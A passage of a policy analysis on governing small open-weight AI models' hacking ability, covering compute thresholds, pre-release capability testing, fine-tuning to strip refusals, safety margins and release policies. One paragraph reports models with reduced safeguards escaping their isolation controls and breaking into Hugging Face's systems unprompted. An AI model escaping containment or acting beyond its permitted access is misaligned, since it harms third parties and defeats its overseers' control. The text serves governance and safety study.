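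A threshold based on that formula would have a different problem, because its result would depend on the user as well as the model. The same weights could be below the threshold at one time and above it at another, and a developer could not know before release whether they would exceed it. Ord points out that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas this one would have to regulate dangerous uses.

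Such a rule would also fit badly with California's plans for updating SB 53. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. Use-time computation does badly on all three criteria, while training compute does fairly well on the first two, although outsiders often have to estimate it.

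Regulators could instead supervise the companies that run models for others. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI and found that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. For example, companies that rent out computing could identify their customers and keep records. Supervising use is harder than supervising training because a host may handle huge numbers of small automated requests, and monitoring them intrudes more on users' privacy.

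Ansari's ratings are for large commercial providers and assume a cooperative provider and users with limited skills. Ansari made all twenty ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The more important limit is that people running open weights on their own hardware have no provider, so governing use can cover a rented copy of GLM-5.3 but not a small model on a user's own gaming card.

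Lower thresholds for models trained to reason at length would apply before release, so they would have a better chance of affecting private use. Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy computation when they run. A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens would cross the lower threshold at about 4.6 billion parameters. The 32.8-billion-parameter model would be well above it, and the 4-billion-parameter model from the second Vienna study would start just below it.

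Ord accepts that such a rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also select far more models, which weakens the case for thresholds as a low-effort filter, unless the first examination were quick. Developers could easily avoid the condition about training by releasing a model without the extra training. Others could then add it cheaply, as Normann and colleagues did. A lower threshold for all models would close that gap but would also cover many that pose little danger.

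A different fine-tuning threshold would not help with this. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an already covered model, according to the California State Assembly. That is about a million times as many operations as Wei and colleagues could have run in their eight hours. A threshold low enough to include their work would also include students and hobbyists, and regulators would have no practical way to find most of them.

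Rules could also apply to companies instead of individual models. SB 53 partly does this, since its revenue condition decides which developers must publish a safety framework. But the framework has to cover only models above 10^26 operations, so Google and Meta can leave out their small open-weight models if those stay below that threshold. A rule for everything a large company releases would include these models without requiring an estimate of use-time computation. The company could then test a small model in a feedback loop, where much of its ability might appear, before publishing the weights.

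This rule would affect models on private hardware only through their original release, and only if the developer was large enough and within the regulator's jurisdiction. It would not cover a research group or start-up with little revenue, or anyone who downloaded the model and trained it further. The Vienna researchers, for example, started from weights that Alibaba had already published.

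## Capability tests and the decision to release weights

The amount of compute used to train a small model can't show what the model will do in a feedback loop, so a developer has to test it before deciding whether to publish the weights. If the test misses something, the developer can correct the mistake later only if the model is closed. Published weights can't be recalled, and users can keep building better scaffolds around them.

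### How companies define dangerous hacking ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main danger levels, High and Critical. The general definition of High, quoted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

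The cybersecurity definition of Critical is more specific. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws, from minor to severe, and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

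OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates Astra as Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating from the company. OpenAI's plain-language account of the rating includes the condition "with the right tools and access", so the account describes a model inside a scaffold, not the weights alone. The definitions may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August.

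The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four capability thresholds, none of them for hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower of these applies to models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons. The other two concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Anthropic covers "cyber offense" in a separate framework, published to comply with California's SB 53, that sorts models into tiers of ability. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", and in the 2025 version the cyber level depended on how much a model would help people carry out high-impact attacks.

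Whether a capability counts as dangerous also depends on who would use the model. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a process that starts from the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on infrastructure, and considers attackers from novices to the most advanced hacking groups. An ability that adds nothing for a government team may add a lot for a beginner, so the same test score can be harmless or alarming depending on the assumed attacker.

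Small models matter most for the help they could give unskilled attackers. None of the small models in the published experiments came close to breaking many hardened systems by itself. But the definition of cyber-offence risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and a model that runs unmonitored on a gaming graphics card could do that long before it met the definition of Critical.

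### How a weak test misplaces a model

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model's hacking ability is below a dangerous level. The developer describes how the model might cause harm, chooses tasks that stand in for those harms, sets the test conditions and reports the results. If the conditions are much less favourable to the model than the ones users will create, the argument fails even if the results are accurate.

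In the first Vienna study, for example, Qwen2.5 7B went from solving one of 12 cases to solving eight once it had better techniques and hints. If a developer had set the danger level at half the cases, the model would have scored well below it on the plain test and been cleared, and users could then have raised its performance above that level.

Too few attempts can mislead in the same way. If a tester makes n independent attempts at a task and all of them fail, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

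(1 − p)^n = 0.05

At 95% confidence, twelve failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 22%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures. Even if all of a tester's attempts fail, a user who makes the same number of attempts could still have up to a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester therefore has to make many more attempts than any one user would, and a popular open-weight model may have thousands of users.

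### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the second of which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what the model could do after someone modified it.

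Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist training data, but could not build such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods. They trained one version of the model on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 CTF tasks with tools for running commands and browsing the web. The attacker's assumed budget was far larger than the $121 that Normann and colleagues later spent on their 4-billion-parameter model.

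The security test used professional-level CTF tasks that the model had not trained on, and five cyber ranges. OpenAI rated four of the ranges easy and one medium. Training raised the CTF score slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High capability threshold. On the ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints.

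The biology scores rose much more than the cyber scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser. The original model had never refused the security tasks, so removing refusals couldn't raise those scores. The browser hardly helped either. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood the time limits on its tools or had trouble using the tools at all. It made poor use of hints, abandoned promising approaches and sometimes guessed the answer instead of continuing to work. It had already had extensive general agent training before the experiment, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred security tasks added little.

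This helps reconcile the study with later experiments in which training made a large difference. CTF-Dojo raised Qwen3-32B's success rate by about ten percentage points, and the second Vienna study raised Qwen3 4B's by more than 50. The Vienna tasks were much narrower, and those models had probably had less agent training beforehand. The gain from further training seems to depend heavily on how much training the original developer had already done, so little or no gain in one model is poor evidence about another.

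Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and had it choose among several possible actions at each step. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

They treated retries separately. To estimate how far repeated attempts could take the model, they fitted the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

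where p is the success rate of a single attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and this is the ordinary formula for pass@k. A lower α makes each extra attempt worth less, since a model tends to fail again on tasks it has already failed. On this curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level set. As an illustration of how much α matters, a model that succeeds on 20% of first attempts would reach 75% after seven attempts if α were 1, but only after 367 if α were about 0.31.

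The figure of 367 attempts is an extrapolation. Like the fitted curve in *Large Language Monkeys*, it is based on the assumption that the model can eventually solve every task. Wallace and colleagues thought that a well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

The second point still holds, but an attacker with a private copy no longer needs to be well resourced. AISI estimated that an attempt at a short security task with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. At that price, 367 attempts would cost about $100. A gaming card that processed 1,000 tokens a second would take about 11 days to run 367 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each.

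### Whether the result would hold in 2026

In other models, developers quickly fixed the weaknesses that had held gpt-oss back. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August 2025, the month of the gpt-oss release, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI linked its recent progress to models that could work by themselves for longer. Both models are closed, but many open-weight models have since improved in the same way. GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps of a harder range, less than a year after gpt-oss scored zero on easy ones.

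Scaffolds have improved too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that theirs was simple and that other researchers had got better results by dividing the work between several agents. They tried some extra methods, but not revising the agent after a failed attempt. In the CyberEvolver experiments, that method beat 16 plain attempts by an average of 13.6 points. Those experiments used larger models, so the gain can't be added directly to gpt-oss's score, but it suggests that a rerun today would find more ability in the same weights, at least on CTF tasks. It is more doubtful that the model would get far on a range, because a better scaffold can't do much for a model that abandons promising approaches.

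The study's second conclusion was about added risk, and the evidence for it is less complete than it looks. Wallace and colleagues compared the biology scores with those of three other open-weight models and found at most a small increase over what people could already download. For hacking, they compared only with o3, so they didn't measure how much gpt-oss added to the hacking ability of existing open models. In 2026 this largely no longer matters for gpt-oss itself, since anyone who wants a capable open model for security work can use GLM-5.3.

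The result is least useful as a guide to new small models. The study tested only the 120-billion-parameter version, on the reasonable assumption that the 20-billion-parameter version was less capable. The result doesn't set an upper limit on the capabilities of small models from 2026, because developers have trained them much more heavily to work as agents. Wallace and colleagues warned that "even small-scale open-source models" might reach High if progress continued.

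A developer repeating the test would also need a new reference point. In 2025 it was enough to show that the open model was weaker than a closed model that was itself below High. The leading closed models are now at High or Critical, so being weaker than them no longer shows that a model is safe. The developer would have to compare the open model with an older model shown to be below High, or test directly for the dangerous ability.

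The study's method has held up better than its numbers. Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker could turn the model into, and they published the failures as well as the scores. They expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers using AI to scale up their operations. That assumption is worth revisiting, because small models are more likely to matter to people who could not have carried out an attack before.

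### Safety margins and retesting

One way to handle uncertain tests is to act before a model reaches the danger level. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer and a fixed 1% of computing for elicitation. In 2024 the company dropped both numbers and instead required testers to match the effort expected of real attackers and estimate informally how much the model would improve with further research. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

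This problem is a better reason for a larger margin than for no margin. GPT-5.3-Codex's rating rose from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when researchers gave it a larger budget to retry the tasks it had failed. If a developer had set the danger level at eight hours, the first test would have put the model at less than half that level. A margin for open weights has to cover both this kind of error and whatever users will invent over the life of the model, which could be years.

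Companies can use smaller margins for closed models because they can test them again. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months of post-training improvements, or sooner if training had scaled up enough. Its current policy requires a report on the risks of all its deployed models every three to six months. If a report reveals a problem, the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

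For open-weight models, much of the outside testing happens after release, too late to affect the decision to release the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 22 days after the weights and called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after that model's weights, and Pogorelec reported Irregular's results on the same model at the end of October.

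Capability tests can still help after a model's weights are released. Defenders learn which attacks to expect, companies that host the model can add monitoring, and the developer can hold back the next version. Retesting an old model in a new scaffold costs far less than training one. But someone has to decide to do it, and there are too many small models and modified copies for government institutes to test them all.

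Thorough testing carries its own risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal security evaluation in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target the company. A current small model is much less likely to do this, but a start-up that wants to find the limits of its model's capabilities still needs a securely isolated test environment.

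### The case for caution

The argument from irreversibility applies whether or not a particular model is dangerous today. AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible". Withholding weights by mistake deprives users of some months of benefit, but the effects of publishing them by mistake last as long as copies exist. This difference favours waiting when tests are likely to underestimate a model, as AISI thinks its own slightly do.

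In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues argued against the release of GLM-5.3, saying it greatly increased the hacking ability available to criminals because it could build complete attacks and had weak safeguards. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, its own model with comparable abilities, to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so a rule against releasing the weights of such models would help its business. That is a reason to check its findings. Government testers in Japan and the US had separately found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues also admit that the model can help defenders.

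The comparison of GLM-5.3's safeguards with those of Claude models is less informative than the findings on ability, because Anthropic hosts and monitors the Claude models. Even strong refusals built into open weights would offer less protection than that. Weak safeguards matter for people who use a model unmodified, but much less for attackers who are willing to modify it. Better refusals would also not address the more basic objection, which is to releasing the weights of a model with this ability at all.

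### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits that hosted models can't fully match. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines, so its data never goes to the developer. AISI points out that the model also stays the same until its user changes it, whereas a developer can change or withdraw a hosted model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to weights. Small models bring these benefits to the most people, because a user needs only one gaming graphics card to run them.

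*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports a political argument for open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing "mass concentration of power" the clearest case for them. If only a few companies control the best systems, they decide who gets help and on what terms. Some experts also think openness makes models safer, as they believe it does for open-source software. The comparison is limited because software makers can fix a flaw for everyone who updates, but a model's developers can't make an attacker give up an old copy.

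Defenders use open models too. While attacking Firefox with GLM-5.3, the researchers found an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired. A small company that can't get into a restricted programme can still run an open model on its own code. But it has to sort through false alarms and install the repairs, while an attacker may need only one exploitable flaw.

Another common defence of a release is that it adds little to what people can already get, and this is often true. Someone who can rent GLM-5.3 gains no new attack skill from running a weaker model on a gaming card. But running the small model themselves keeps their activity private from a hosting company, a difference that benchmark scores don't measure.

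The argument is also weaker when many developers use it in turn. If each new open model scores three points higher than the best existing one, every developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, yet after ten releases the best open model is 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. Anthropic's policy restricts similar reasoning about its own models. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks that other developers already impose, it must still acknowledge any significant absolute risk. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and the trust that oversees it must both approve.

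### Lambert's second thoughts

In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert took the lack of visible harm from GLM-5.3 as a sign that warnings about open models had been too dramatic. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up an existing trend.

A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people in the industry called "Black October", was then followed by a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but was now "nervous about it". Lambert conceded that "fine" had needed a definition, and defined it as an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software, without a collapse of public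 infrastructure. Lambert also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability in measured terms.

Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, which benchmark scores tend to obscure. In the Firefox experiment, the attack worked only if the victim visited a prepared web page. A criminal would still have had to bring people to that page and profit from what the attack stole.

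The October events don't clearly support either side. A surge in published flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first, which is the purpose of a head start. Lambert doesn't attribute the surge to open models, and attributing any of it to small ones would be even harder. But the events do weaken the inference from a quiet first month, because one month was evidently too short to judge.

### Release policies and small models

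Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Axios, it gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions and delayed the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of cyberattacks and have no planned date for dropping the requirement.

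A two-week delay is long enough to find and repair some flaws, but not to get the repairs onto most computers. A developer could delay a small model in the same way, with the same complete control over the date. The benefit would usually be smaller, because defenders already have stronger models and would learn little from a weaker one. A delay makes more sense if outsiders use it to test the small model in a good scaffold. Once the delay ends, it has no effect on people who train the model further.

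Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has one advantage over delaying release, because its effects remain in the weights after they are released. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and used about half the usual amount of some biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had trained on the full amount. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the data had no clear effect. A more thorough filter might do better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which Wallace and colleagues cite, argues that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open weights.

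Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking, which is the area where feedback works best. A developer can leave out specialist documents about pathogens and still have a good general model, but much of what an attacker needs is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks. A small model can also regain a missing skill from a teacher's successful attempts or from practice against a checker, as the Vienna training showed for privilege escalation.

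Defenders can get a head start even if no one controls the model. In its October proposals, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders have better tools than most attackers. It wants defenders to use this time before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. Its blueprint also asks governments to require developers, hosts and users of AI to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in this approach because it sells tools for defenders, but repaired software is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

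Strengthening defences is the policy that applies most directly to small models. A column in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 "running locally, on a computer on their desk". It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should put more effort into securing government and private systems. Limited evidence suggests that small models trail the frontier by longer than large open models do, which gives defenders more time before a given skill reaches a home computer. That time helps only if people go beyond finding vulnerabilities, even 10,000 of them, and install the fixes.

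It may be too early to conclude that the spread of dangerous capabilities can't be limited, since no small model has come close to Mythos 5 on a long attack. Restrictions on the largest models can still slow the spread of the most serious capabilities, even if they don't affect a 27-billion-parameter model already on thousands of computers.

Politicians in Washington have focused on other parts of the problem. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead.

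If such a ban covered all Chinese models, it would stop contractors and infrastructure operators from using even small ones like Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, but a procurement rule would not bind attackers. More support for American open models might even increase the supply of capable small ones. The proposal therefore addresses dependence on China much more than misuse.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The requirement would apply while the decision to release is still reversible. The bill had not become law by early December. Its effect on small models would depend on what counts as advanced. A definition based on training compute or on comparison with the frontier would leave most of them out.

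A definition based on fixed dangerous abilities could include small models, but the regulator would then need to know which ones to test. A quick first test in a standard feedback loop could filter them, provided the regulator improved the loop as scaffolds got better. The regulator would also need some power over the developer. Alibaba could publish a small model from China without American approval, and the regulator could do little about a group that privately improved a model already released.
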